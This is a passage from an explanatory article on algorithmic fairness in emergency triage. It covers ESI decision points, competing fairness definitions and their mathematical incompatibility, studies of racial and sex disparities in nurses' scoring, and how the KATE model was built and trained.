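# Can a Machine Learning Triage Model Be Less Biased Than Clinicians?

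## Emergency triage, trained models and what "bias" can mean

Triage means sorting patients by acuity, or how urgently they need care. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually does this in the first minutes after a patient arrives, and the nurse's score helps determine who goes straight to a treatment room and who waits. US emergency departments had more than 143 million visits in 2018, and about 94% of those departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent). Both figures come from the *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) of the Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the scale.

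Researchers and companies have also trained software to produce such scores, and some of them argue that it can be fairer than a nurse. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, wrote that their model, KATE, "operates independently of contextual factors" and may reduce racial and social bias. Testing a claim like that requires first defining "unbiased", because several common definitions are incompatible and a model that meets one can fail another.

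### What the triage nurse decides

The nurse first checks the patient's general appearance, effort of breathing, pulse and skin. This can be enough to identify a patient close to collapse, and the nurse does not delay that patient's treatment to take a full set of vital signs. For everyone else, the nurse takes a short history, does a focused examination and measures vital signs such as pulse and breathing. The Emergency Nurses Association divides the judgement that follows into four decision points, A to D, which the nurse must take in order.

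At decision point A the nurse asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs or blood. If so, the patient is level 1 and the scoring stops. At B the nurse asks whether the patient is at high risk of getting worse. Signs of a stroke, chest pain that suggests a heart attack, fever during chemotherapy, new confusion, and severe pain or distress all point to level 2. The nurse has a lot of discretion in this step. A patient who rates pain at 7 out of 10 or higher is a candidate for level 2, but not every such patient is assigned to it. Severe pain from a sickle cell crisis means level 2, while someone with a very painful limb injury and intact nerves and circulation can wait with ice and painkillers.

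Only patients whom the nurse has judged stable reach C, where the nurse predicts how many types of resource they will use, such as laboratory tests, imaging, intravenous fluids or a specialist's opinion. Two different blood tests count as one type because both are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. At D the nurse checks the vital signs against limits for the patient's age. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider moving the patient up to level 2, but doesn't require it. In one of the handbook's examples, a 28-year-old with abdominal pain, a pulse of 120 and a last period eight weeks ago moves from level 3 to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from an ectopic pregnancy. In another, a 34-year-old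 with abdominal pain, a pulse of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs stays at level 3.

Nurses assign levels 1 and 2 on acuity alone and sort the remaining patients by the resources they are expected to need. Giving level 3 to a patient who belongs in level 2 therefore means, in effect, judging that a person at risk can safely wait. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California and found that nurses had assigned level 3 in 61.4% of them. When nurses undertriaged patients (scored them as less urgent than they were), they most often assigned level 3 instead of level 2. The level can also affect where patients are treated. Among the 252 patients compared in *Does Practice Match Protocol?*, level 2 patients made up 70% of those in the acute care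 area, and level 3 patients made up 74% of those on the fast track.

How much a low score costs depends on the illness. In a later study, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, looked at three emergencies. Undertriaged patients with a tear in the aorta waited about 46 minutes for doctors to order a CT scan, against 37 for correctly triaged patients, and spent about an hour longer in the department. With bleeding around the brain, the scan order came only two minutes later, but the order for blood pressure drugs came 33 minutes later. For heart attacks there was no meaningful delay, most likely because nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for a rapid electrocardiogram. (Some of these patients were at level 2 and belonged in level 1, so the delays describe undertriage in general and not this one boundary.)

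The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also less sharp than the flowchart suggests. *Emergency Severity Index Stratified by Post-Triage Lactate* reports that, among admitted patients, 3.2% at level 2 and 2.6% at level 3 died in hospital. Admitted patients are the sicker part of level 3, so these figures don't make the two levels equivalent, but they do mean that many seriously ill patients are assigned to level 3.

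### What a trained model learns from

A supervised model learns from past cases. Each case pairs inputs, here the information available at triage, with a label, the answer the model should predict. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels. KATE, for instance, uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each focused on the cases that the earlier trees got wrong. A prediction counts as wrong whenever it differs from the label, even if the label itself is mistaken.

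Triage has no obvious label, so developers have to choose one. *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) used demographics, vital signs, complaints and existing illnesses as inputs and patients' later clinical outcomes as labels. Ivanov and colleagues used ESI scores instead. They argued that later outcomes are a poor guide for some conditions, such as a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose, where a patient may be close to death on arrival and go home after treatment. But labels based on nurses' scores include the nurses' mistakes.

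The label is separate from the reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome that evaluators treat as correct when they grade nurses and models. KATE's training labels were nurses' scores, some of which clinicians had reviewed and corrected. Its reference standard was a set of 729 records that three clinicians had scored without seeing the hospital's score. If the developers had graded everyone against the nurses' original scores instead, a model that reproduced those scores exactly, including the errors, would have got full marks, and no model could have outperformed the nurses.

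Reference standards also have faults. Sax and colleagues based theirs on what happened after triage. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if staff later gave one of a list of critical treatments, and a level 2 or 3 patient counted as overtriaged (scored as more urgent than necessary) if they used fewer than two resources. A computer can grade millions of visits this way, but the standard leaves out pain and distress, which are hard to recover from records. When Sax and colleagues checked records by hand for their 2025 study, they agreed with fewer than half of the overtriage classifications. Some of the misclassified patients had heart attacks that ambulance crews had already diagnosed. They were rightly assigned level 1, but counted as overtriaged because they moved on to the next stage of care without receiving a critical treatment in the department.

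A good overall performance score does not show whether a model is biased. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness in adults and got an AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. The reviewers point out that this result does not establish that a model beats conventional triage at the cut-off where staff would act on its prediction. The AUC also combines all patients, so a model could rank one group well and another badly and still have a high AUC.

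### Two things called "context"

The KATE claim about "contextual factors" covers two different things: the patient's demographics (such as race, sex or income) and the nurse's working conditions during triage (crowding, interruptions, time pressure and staffing).

The Emergency Nurses Association treats the influence of working conditions and demographic bias as separate problems. It warns that colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full, and it removed two questions from decision point B because nurses had been scoring patients according to the beds available. It also warns that racial, age and gender bias can lead nurses to ignore critical cues.

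The effects of crowding and bias between groups require separate evidence. A full waiting room might lead a nurse to score every patient a little too low, which would be dangerous but would not favour any group. A nurse on a quiet night might still score two groups differently. Crowding can also increase bias between groups if haste makes people rely more on stereotypes. But a model whose scores stay the same when the department fills up could still be biased by race, and removing race from its inputs would not address the effects of crowding.

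### Four things "no bias" can mean

A disparity is any difference between groups in scores or outcomes, whatever its cause. Bias is a difference between groups' scores that medical need does not justify. If nurses give 80-year-olds more urgent scores than 20-year-olds, that is a disparity, but probably a justified one. Several studies have found racial differences in the scores nurses give patients with similar complaints, and these are harder to explain by need. Someone who says a model has no bias could mean that it has any of four properties.

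The simplest sense of "unbiased" is blindness, which means that the model does not receive a named attribute as an input. It matters which attribute is named, because a model can be blind to race and still use sex, as KATE does. Anyone with the list of inputs can check for blindness, but it guarantees little about the scores. Other inputs can act as proxies that let the model partly infer the missing attribute. Even without any inference, the remaining inputs may work better for one group than for another. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes a mathematical model in which the scoring rule has no access to a person's group, and notes that the rule can still be biased between groups.

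In a counterfactual test, the tester changes a patient's stated race or sex, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the model's score changes. A model that is blind to race automatically passes if only the race field changes, so the test adds nothing for such a model. The test is also narrower than the idea behind it. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) takes that idea from Kusner and colleagues, who called a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. A person who had belonged to a different group might also have had a different medical record, which editing one word doesn't capture.

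A model has equal error rates when its undertriage and overtriage rates are each the same in every group. The undertriage rate is the share of urgent patients whom the model fails to flag, and the overtriage rate is the share of non-urgent patients whom it flags. Undertriage figures can look very different depending on the denominator. Sax and colleagues reported undertriage in 3.3% of all visits, but about a third of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment had been assigned level 3 or a less urgent level.

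Another criterion is equal calibration. Of the patients in each group that a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to be urgent. Otherwise the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, and a nurse who knew that would have good reason to interpret it differently by race.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Young and Matthews tested DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model, on pairs of triage cases that differed only in the patient's sex and first name. Its calibration gap between men and women, judged by hospital admissions, was only 0.013, yet it scored the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male version. Conversely, a model that flagged heart attacks by chest pain alone, with no input for sex, would give the same score if the patient's sex were swapped. But it would miss more women if more women than men arrived with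 nausea or fatigue instead of chest pain.

### Why no model can have all of them

The conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is arithmetic, so better engineering would not remove it. For example, suppose a model flags 80% of urgent patients and 10% of non-urgent patients in each of two groups of 100, where group A has 20 urgent patients and group B has 10.

| | Group A | Group B |
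|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 20 | 10 |
| Urgent patients flagged | 16 | 8 |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 8 | 9 |
| Flags that are right | 16 of 24 (67%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Unflagged patients who are urgent | 4 of 76 (5%) | 2 of 83 (2%) |

The model's error rates are the same in both groups, so by that measure it treats them alike. But a flagged patient has a two-in-three chance of urgent illness in group A and a less than even chance in group B. The flag is therefore not equally calibrated, because equal calibration of a yes-or-no flag requires those chances to match.

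The developer could not fix this just by catching more of group B's urgent patients. Even if the model flagged all 10, with the same 9 false alarms, only 53% of its flags in group B would be correct. Cutting only group B's false alarms, from 9 to 4, would raise the share of correct flags to 67%, but the overtriage rate would then be about 4% in group B and 10% in group A. Adding 10 false alarms in group A would make the shares equal, but it would make the model worse, lowering group A's share of correct flags to 47% and raising its overtriage rate to 22.5%.

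Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule. If *p* is the share of a group that is urgent and *v* is the share of flags that are right, then

overtriage rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − undertriage rate).

If *v* is the same in two groups and *p* is not, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups. Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had shown that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and its makers replied that a high-risk score was right equally often for both. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended, so both claims could be true.

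Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for graded risk scores, which the numbers above can illustrate. If a model is calibrated, the risks it assigns within a group must add up to the number of urgent patients in that group. Let *x* be the average score of non-urgent patients and *y* the average score of urgent ones, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Group A then gives 80*x* + 20*y* = 20, and group B gives 90*x* + 10*y* = 10. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means perfect prediction. So all the conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of urgent illness. Even meeting them all approximately requires being close to one of those two cases.

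The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to nurses as well as software. A model's failure to meet one of these conditions is therefore not evidence that it is more biased than the nurses it advises. Comparing their bias requires applying the same measure to both.

Someone still has to choose the measure, and the stakes in triage differ from those in court. A high-risk score can deprive a defendant of freedom, whereas an urgent score gets a patient seen sooner. Missing an urgent patient is therefore the more serious error in triage, which is a strong reason to prioritize equal undertriage rates. But undertriage rates, like calibration, depend on a reference standard. If doctors investigate one group less thoroughly, some of its urgent patients are never counted, and both measures will be wrong. Blindness and success on counterfactual tests are much easier to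 demonstrate because they need no reference standard, but they don't show whether the sick patients in each group are seen in time.

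## What is known about bias in nurses' triage decisions

Researchers can't blind a triage nurse to a patient's race or sex, so they look for bias in the scores nurses give. They have compared those scores with the care patients later received, with the scores the ESI rules would have produced, and with other nurses' scores for an actor playing the same case. Most of these studies find that Black patients in US emergency departments get less urgent scores than White patients, though a few find no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. The reasons for the gap are much less clear.

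### Scores judged by later care

Sax and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente conducted the largest study. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses ranked treatments by how critical they were, then wrote a rule for each ESI level.

| Level the nurse assigned | Later care that means undertriage | Later care that means overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two types of resource and no critical treatment |
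| 2 | A lifesaving step within an hour of arrival | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | A lifesaving step at any time, or another critical treatment | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | More than one type of resource, admission, or any listed treatment | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, admission, or any listed treatment | (not possible) |

Lifesaving steps include a ventilator, a transfusion, and a transfer straight to intensive care or an operating room. The group revised the rules against more than 400 records and then tested them on another 200, where clinicians who had not seen the computer's verdict agreed with it 96% of the time. (Their later hand check of overtriage in three emergencies went much worse, as the previous section described.)

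By these rules, nurses overtriaged 28.9% of the 5.3 million visits and undertriaged 3.3%. About two-thirds of the undertriage may have mattered little clinically, such as when a level 4 patient used two types of resource instead of one. More serious undertriage occurred in about 1.1% of all visits.

Sax and colleagues found that nurses undertriaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by White patients. After they adjusted for age, sex, neighbourhood poverty, existing illnesses, vital signs, hospital and several other factors, Black patients still had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients. The adjusted risk for Hispanic and Asian patients was within about 1% of that for White patients, too close to count as a difference.

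The 18.5% figure compares undertriaged patients with correctly triaged ones and leaves out the overtriaged. The same calculation on the raw counts gives an excess of about 45% for Black patients, so the adjustment removed more than half of the difference. Some of the removed difference may still be unfair to patients. Undertriage rates varied threefold between the 21 hospitals, and if Black patients more often attend hospitals with weaker triage, adjusting for hospital hides that harm. That would be a different problem from a nurse scoring two similar patients differently.

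Counting undertriage per visit can also mislead, because a group with more emergencies will have more missed ones even if nurses are equally good at spotting emergencies in every group. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 White patients and 36 of every 1,000 Black patients need critical treatment, and nurses miss a third in each group. They will undertriage 10 White patients and 12 Black patients per thousand, which is a 20% higher risk per visit for Black patients. Adjusting for illnesses and vital signs reduces this problem, but removes it only if those records capture every difference in risk. In the Kaiser data, the drug that most often led to a level 3 visit being counted as serious undertriage was concentrated dextrose, a treatment for low blood sugar, and just over half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug.

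Black patients also had a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. If nurses simply rated Black patients as less urgent, overtriage should have been less common among them. Nurses may judge Black patients less accurately in both directions. Physicians could also cause the higher overtriage rate by ordering fewer tests for Black patients, since a level 3 patient who uses only one type of resource counts as overtriaged, however sick the patient seemed on arrival. Ordering fewer tests would also hide some undertriage at levels 4 and 5, where the standard detects it through resource use.

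Studies of children have also found both undertriage and overtriage. *ER Triage for Children's Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias* (Lurie Children's, 2026) reported that two-thirds of triage scores for behavioural health visits did not match the care the child received. According to ALiEM's *mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, a summary of the same research for clinicians, the adjusted odds of undertriage were 28% higher for Black children and 46% higher for Hispanic children, but Black children's odds of overtriage were also 17% higher. Nurses had put 83.5% of all these visits at level 2, so the scale barely separated the children by urgency. In a Kaiser study of more than a million children's visits for any reason, The Hospitalist reported, nurses overtriaged 58.5% and scored only 34.1% correctly. Because the study's standard classified most scores as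 too urgent, it is unclear how many of those errors nurses could have avoided with the information available at triage.

### Less urgent scores, more medical work

*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) checked nurses' triage scores against how much work physicians later did. It measured that work in work relative value units, which reflect the effort and complexity of a physician's evaluation and procedures. The study covered 249,829 adult visits to seven hospitals in the northeastern US for chest pain, shortness of breath, abdominal pain, a fall, or nausea and vomiting.

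For chest pain, the average ESI score was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, where a higher score means less urgent. Physicians then did more work for Black and Hispanic patients, averaging 4.32 and 4.13 units of work respectively, compared with 3.55 for White patients. If the Black and Hispanic patients had really been less ill, one would expect physicians to have done less work for them.

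Nearly all of these patients were at level 2 or 3, so a gap of 0.07 on the five-point scale corresponds to roughly seven more Black patients in every hundred at level 3 instead of level 2. The gaps varied by complaint. Black and White patients had the same average score for shortness of breath, and Asian patients' scores differed clearly from White patients' only after falls.

Age confounds this comparison because the White patients were older (median 56, against 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients), and chest pain or a fall is more worrying in an older person. Joseph and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison among patients under 50. The gap between Black and White patients hardly changed for chest pain (0.06) but halved for falls, from 0.20 to 0.10. Age therefore explains much of the gap for falls but little of the gap for chest pain. The comparison still did not adjust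 for vital signs, which a nurse would have seen.

Language also complicates the result, though it seems unlikely to explain much of the 0.13 gap in triage scores between Hispanic and White patients. English was the primary language of 97% of the White patients and 52% of the Hispanic patients. A triage nurse may not have time to work through an interpreter, and a hurried interview can miss important details. A physician facing the same barrier may order extra tests to make up for a thin history, and the extra work would then be a sign of poor communication more than of how ill the patient was. Physicians did do much more work for chest pain patients whose primary language was not English (4.38 units against 3.70), but those patients' triage scores were less urgent by only 0.03.

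The difference in the amount of work can also run in the other direction. *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022) found that White patients at a single hospital had both more urgent scores and more intensive evaluations. One reason may be that triage affects the amount of work. The paper notes that nurses who give a patient an urgent score may order tests before a physician gets involved, which adds to the total. That effect would make urgent scores look justified after the fact. It makes the 2023 result more striking, since the extra work there went to patients with less urgent scores, but it also shows that the amount of work is a poor measure of medical need.

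### Complaints that rest on the patient's word

If bias affects triage, it should have the most effect when a nurse has to decide how far to believe a patient. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 297,355 adult visits to one Boston hospital. Nurses there used the hospital's own guidelines, not yet the ESI, to send each patient to a low-, middle- or high-acuity treatment area.

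The table gives the adjusted odds of going to the high-acuity area, relative to White patients. A value of 0.77 means the odds were 23% lower. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

| Complaint | Visits | Black patients | Hispanic patients |
|---|---|---|---|
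| Chest pain | 16,171 | 0.77 (0.67–0.88) | 0.88 (0.78–0.99) |
| Shortness of breath | 13,150 | 0.79 (0.68–0.92) | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) |
| Any pain | 73,486 | 0.83 (0.75–0.92) | 0.89 (0.82–0.97) |
| Fever | 4,108 | 1.08 (0.85–1.37) | 1.00 (0.77–1.30) |
| Low blood pressure | 6,331 | 0.99 (0.70–1.41) | 0.99 (0.76–1.29) |
| Altered mental status | 638 | 1.06 (0.44–2.54) | 1.07 (0.46–2.51) |

The gaps appear for symptoms that patients describe and not for problems that someone else can observe or measure. For strokes and the most clear-cut heart attacks, a protocol sent every patient to the high-acuity area, so no gap could appear. This is probably the best evidence that discretion matters. But the findings of no difference in the lower half of the table are weaker than they sound. The interval for altered mental status is wide enough to include a gap twice as large as the one for chest pain, and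 even the interval for low blood pressure includes the chest pain figure.

Peitzman and colleagues also analyzed separately the patients who finished their visit in the high-acuity area. Among them, Black patients had 47% higher odds than White patients of having started in a lower-acuity area, and Hispanic patients had 27% higher odds. For Black patients with chest pain, the figure was 68%. This comparison avoids the per-visit problem in the Kaiser study because everyone in it ended up needing intensive care of some kind. But it can't separate patients the nurse misjudged from those who got worse later. The analysis also adjusted for whether the hospital admitted the patient, a decision made after triage, and it left out vital signs.

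Two smaller studies from the 2026 meeting of the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM) did include vital signs. *Patient Demographic Factors in Emergency Department Triage Acuity and Care Timeliness* (2026) covers 5,788 adults with chest pain at one hospital. Black patients had 9% lower odds than White patients of getting level 2 instead of level 3, and women had 12% lower odds than men. Both gaps are statistically significant, but the gap for Black patients is much smaller than Peitzman and colleagues' 23%.

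*Racial Disparities in Triage Acuity and Time to Provider in Adult Patients* (2026) conflicts more directly with the Boston result. Among 854 adults with fever, Black patients had 40% lower odds of getting level 2 after adjustment for temperature, oxygen level and blood pressure. Level 2 patients waited an average of 60 minutes for a clinician, compared with 130 minutes for level 3 patients. Temperature alone does not determine an ESI score, so nurses' discretion could plausibly affect fever cases too. But in the same model, the odds ratio for a raised heart rate was about 60, with an interval from 10 to 354. Such an unstable estimate suggests that there were too few data for so many adjustments, and the fever gap needs to be tested in a larger study before anyone relies on it.

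### Nurses compared with the ESI rules

Later care reflects physicians' choices as well as patients' needs, so Romero Milà, Coggan and colleagues (2026) used the ESI handbook as the reference standard instead. They coded it as a set of computer rules based on keywords and vital signs, and applied the rules to 1.4 million visits. Under such rules, a given word in the recorded complaint, or a vital sign beyond a set limit, has the same effect on every patient's score. The researchers can then match patients from different groups who score the same under the rules, and check whether nurses triaged them the same way.

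Some of the same researchers used matching in an earlier study of 389,835 adult visits to another Boston hospital, *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (Coggan, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025). They calculated the probability that a patient would be Black rather than White from the patient's complaint, pain rating, vital signs, time and means of arrival, and recent visits. They then paired Black and White patients with nearly equal probabilities, which made the two groups similar on all of these factors. Black patients still had 24% lower odds than White patients of getting level 1 or 2. The odds were 21% lower for Hispanic patients and 11% lower for Asian patients, and men had 16% higher odds than women.

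In the rule-based study, the gaps were larger among patients the rules rated as lower risk. A likely explanation is that these patients require more judgment from the nurse, for instance about whether bad abdominal pain with normal vital signs is enough for level 2. This fits the pattern Peitzman and colleagues found with subjective complaints.

The rules can also give a biased measure of nurses' decisions. The handbook often has nurses "consider" a higher level, which a program has to turn into a yes or a no. The program also relies on what the nurse wrote down. If a nurse records one patient's "crushing chest pain" but shortens another's to "discomfort", a keyword rule will rate the second patient as less urgent and count the nurse's low rating as correct. Matching has the same weakness because it also relies on the nurse's record of the complaint being accurate. Bias in how nurses record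 complaints would make the measured gap too small.

Romero Milà, Coggan and colleagues also projected how patients' length of stay would change if the rules replaced nurses' scores. To do so, they had to assume how staff would respond to the new scores, which past records can't test. They inferred a fall in disparity from those records and did not observe one in a working department.

### Experiments with actors and photographs

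*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), another study from the SAEM meeting, was an experiment using videos of four triage cases. The researchers filmed each case with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor to vary the patient's apparent race or ethnicity while keeping the illness the same. They took the correct scores from the ESI handbook. Each nurse saw one randomly chosen version of each case. Of 805 nurses invited from five emergency departments, 191 (24%) responded, and they completed 721 cases in total.

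The nurses undertriaged Hispanic actors in 24% of cases, Black actors in 22% and White actors in 18%. A test across all three groups gave a p-value of 0.48, which means that differences at least this large would occur about half the time if the actor's group had no effect. The researchers then adjusted for case difficulty, the actors' sex, and the tendency of some nurses and departments to score lower in general. After this adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic than for White actors (confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.002 to 2.82). For Black actors they were 53% higher (0.91 to 2.56).

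By the usual convention, the Hispanic result is significant and the Black result is not, but the two estimates are close and both are very imprecise, so they don't show that the nurses were biased against one group and fair to the other. The experiment was small. If the cases were split evenly, each group had about 240, and the six-point gap between Hispanic and White actors has a margin of error of about seven points. Results on the other questions were also mixed. Nurses thought 37% of the Hispanic actors very likely to need admission, against 49% of the White actors, but there was no clear difference in where they would have sent the patients to wait or be treated.

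Randomization removes confounders such as age and insurance from the comparison between nurses, but it doesn't make the three actors identical. With one actor from each group in each case, an actor who looks calmer or speaks more softly could create an apparent ethnic difference. Recruiting more nurses would not fix this, though using more actors per group would help. The response rate was also low, and nurses who volunteer for a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In addition, a nurse watching a video has no other patients waiting.

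In a larger experiment using still images, *Do emergency medicine health care workers rate triage level of chest pain* (2024), 1,563 clinicians each read the same chest pain case alongside one of eight images. They gave high priority to 47% of the patients who appeared Black and 58% of those who appeared White, a gap of 11 points with an interval from 4 to 18. The gap by sex was similar, with 49% of women and 62% of men given high priority. Patients who appeared North African or southeast Asian got nearly the same priority as White patients. Only 39% of the respondents were nurses and most of the others were emergency physicians, so the figures describe emergency staff in general. Still, the differences are hard to explain by anything except the images, and chest pain is one of the complaints for which hospital records show a gap.

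Haider, Schneider and colleagues (2015), in *Unconscious race and class biases among registered nurses*, gave 245 surgical nurses an implicit association test, which infers unconscious preferences from how people pair words or pictures. Only 15% of the nurses showed no racial preference, and most of the rest preferred White people. The nurses then made decisions about eight written cases with the patient's race or class randomly varied, and their test scores did not correlate with those decisions. These were not triage nurses, and they could not see or hear a patient in the written cases. Still, the study suggests that an unconscious preference on a test is poor evidence of biased care.

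### How much of the disparity is bias

The written case was the same for everyone in the experiments, so differences in patients' health are unlikely to explain the whole disparity. But the experiments don't measure how much of it has other causes. Patients in a real department differ in ways that the records don't capture, and Coggan and colleagues give income, medical history and having a relative there to speak up as examples. They had no insurance data for patients who went home, and could estimate crowding only roughly, from the time of day. People who struggle to see a regular doctor may also come to the emergency department with milder problems, in which case less urgent scores would be correct.

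A study can get around the missing information by including only people with similar access to care. *Ethnic Disparities in Emergency Severity Index Scores* (2015) covers 359,642 triage decisions by 774 nurses in the US veterans' health system, where all patients had the same public provider. Before any adjustment, every group except American Indian and Alaska Native patients was more likely than White patients to get a non-urgent score of 4 or 5. Because the patients shared a provider, differences in access are a less convincing explanation, but differences in age and illness could still explain the results.

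Coggan and colleagues found that, at the same triage score, Black patients had 26% lower odds of admission than White patients and Hispanic patients had 32% lower odds, after adjustment for diagnoses and later vital signs. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) reports the same pattern among Black and Hispanic children at levels 2 and 3. These results seem at first to be evidence against bias in nurses' triage decisions. If nurses demanded stronger evidence of illness from Black patients before giving them an urgent score, the Black patients who got one should be sicker than White patients at the same level and more likely to need admission.

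This doesn't show that the nurses were unbiased, for two reasons. Physicians decide who is admitted, and they may be slower to admit Black patients. And even if every admission decision were correct, nurses could still miss a larger share of one group's emergencies while a smaller share of that group's urgent scores were correct. In the previous section's example of two groups of 100, suppose nurses caught 16 of the 20 urgent patients in group A but only 7 of the 10 in group B, with the same numbers of false alarms as before (8 and 9). They would have missed 20% of group A's emergencies and 30% of group B's, but 67% of the urgent scores in group A would be right, against only 44% in group B. Something like this could happen in Boston, where 42% of White patients' visits and 27% of Black patients' visits ended in admission. It would also reconcile the low admission rates with Peitzman and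 colleagues' finding that nurses more often underestimated the urgency of Black patients who ended up in the high-acuity area.

The most direct contrary evidence is *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine* (Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain, 2025), a study at a children's trauma centre. White children had about twice the odds of undertriage that Black children had, and Hispanic children had 1.7 times the odds that Black children had. A child counted as undertriaged if the nurse had assigned level 4 or 5 and the hospital then admitted the child or gave oxygen, intravenous drugs or inhaled medication. If physicians treated White children more readily, this definition would count more of them as undertriaged. The same objection applies to the Kaiser study, so it would be inconsistent to accept one result and dismiss the other.

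Bias probably leads nurses to give some Black patients less urgent scores, especially for chest pain and other complaints where the nurse has to weigh the patient's account. The evidence is similar for women with chest pain but comes from fewer of the studies reviewed here, and among Kaiser patients overall, women's adjusted risk of undertriage was 19% lower than men's. Findings for Hispanic patients vary most from place to place. Joseph and colleagues found larger gaps for them than for Black patients, while Sax and colleagues found almost none. Findings on language are also inconsistent. Berkowitz and colleagues found 60% higher odds of undertriage where families preferred Spanish, but Kaiser patients whose primary language was not English had a slightly lower risk than English speakers. A gap measured at one hospital is therefore a poor estimate of the gap at another.

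## The KATE model and its claim to be independent of context

If seeing a patient's race leads some nurses to underestimate how ill the patient is, software that never receives the patient's race might avoid the error. Mednition, a company in Burlingame, California, sells KATE partly on this basis. KATE calculates its own ESI score during triage and can alert the nurse when the two scores differ. In their 2020 paper on building and testing KATE, Ivanov and colleagues claimed that it "operates independently of contextual factors."

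That paper claims in its abstract that KATE "may mitigate" racial and social biases and in its conclusion that KATE "mitigates" them, but none of the results in between justify dropping the "may". When Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2021) published the study in the *Journal of Emergency Nursing*, their abstract was more cautious, claiming that KATE "may mitigate biases" without specifying which ones.

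All three versions of the claim are inferences from KATE's inputs. The researchers did not compare its scores for patients of different races, or for busy and quiet shifts. They acknowledged that their data contained nothing about the conditions in which the nurses had worked, so they couldn't have made the second comparison.

### From a triage note to a score

The records came from two urban emergency departments in 2015 and 2016, one in a community hospital in the western US and the other in a major trauma centre in the Midwest. Ivanov and colleagues started with 166,175 visits. They excluded visits by children under one year old and visits whose records lacked an ESI score, a reason for the visit, or four or more vital signs, which left 147,052.

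Much of a triage record is free text, which a language-processing program converts into inputs for KATE. The program splits the text into sentences and words, picks out noun phrases, and looks them up in a large collection of medical dictionaries. Each match becomes an input. "Chest pain", "denies chest pain" and a past heart attack are three different inputs, while "three days" and "a few days" go into the same category. Reviewers checked 9,506 terms that the program had extracted from 800 records and found 98.5% of them accurate.

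The developers also constructed new inputs from the raw ones. Some flag high-risk presentations from the ESI handbook or count the vital signs in a dangerous range. Others count the missing vital signs and the medical terms in the reason for the visit. The developers then trained gradient-boosted trees to predict the ESI score from the raw and constructed inputs, and the trees used 7,679 of the 26,332 available. The constructed inputs contributed 46% of the model's predictive power.

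KATE does not use ethnicity, socio-economic status or geography. Ivanov and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving out race and socio-economic status: that relying on them reduces accuracy, and that there is no biological or clinical basis for giving them weight. The five studies they cited for the first reason are about disparities in the care clinicians give, not about how a model performs when a developer removes race.

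The model does receive the patient's age and sex, how and from where the patient arrived, family and social history, and risk factors such as alcohol and drug abuse. There are good medical reasons to include these, since an ambulance arrival is more likely to be urgent and someone who drinks heavily may be in dangerous withdrawal. But several of these inputs are also plausible proxies for income. And if nurses at the two hospitals took complaints less seriously from people with a history of drug use, KATE could have learned to do the same. Leaving out race and income doesn't protect against that kind of social bias, or against bias by sex.

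### Whose judgement KATE learned

KATE's labels began as the scores nurses had given. The researchers expected many of these to be wrong, so they had clinicians review some of the records. To choose which ones, they used five-fold cross-validation. They split the records into five parts, trained a model on four, and had it predict the scores in the fifth. They repeated this for each part, so every record had a prediction from a model that had not trained on it. They then chose records for review from those where the prediction differed from the nurse's score.

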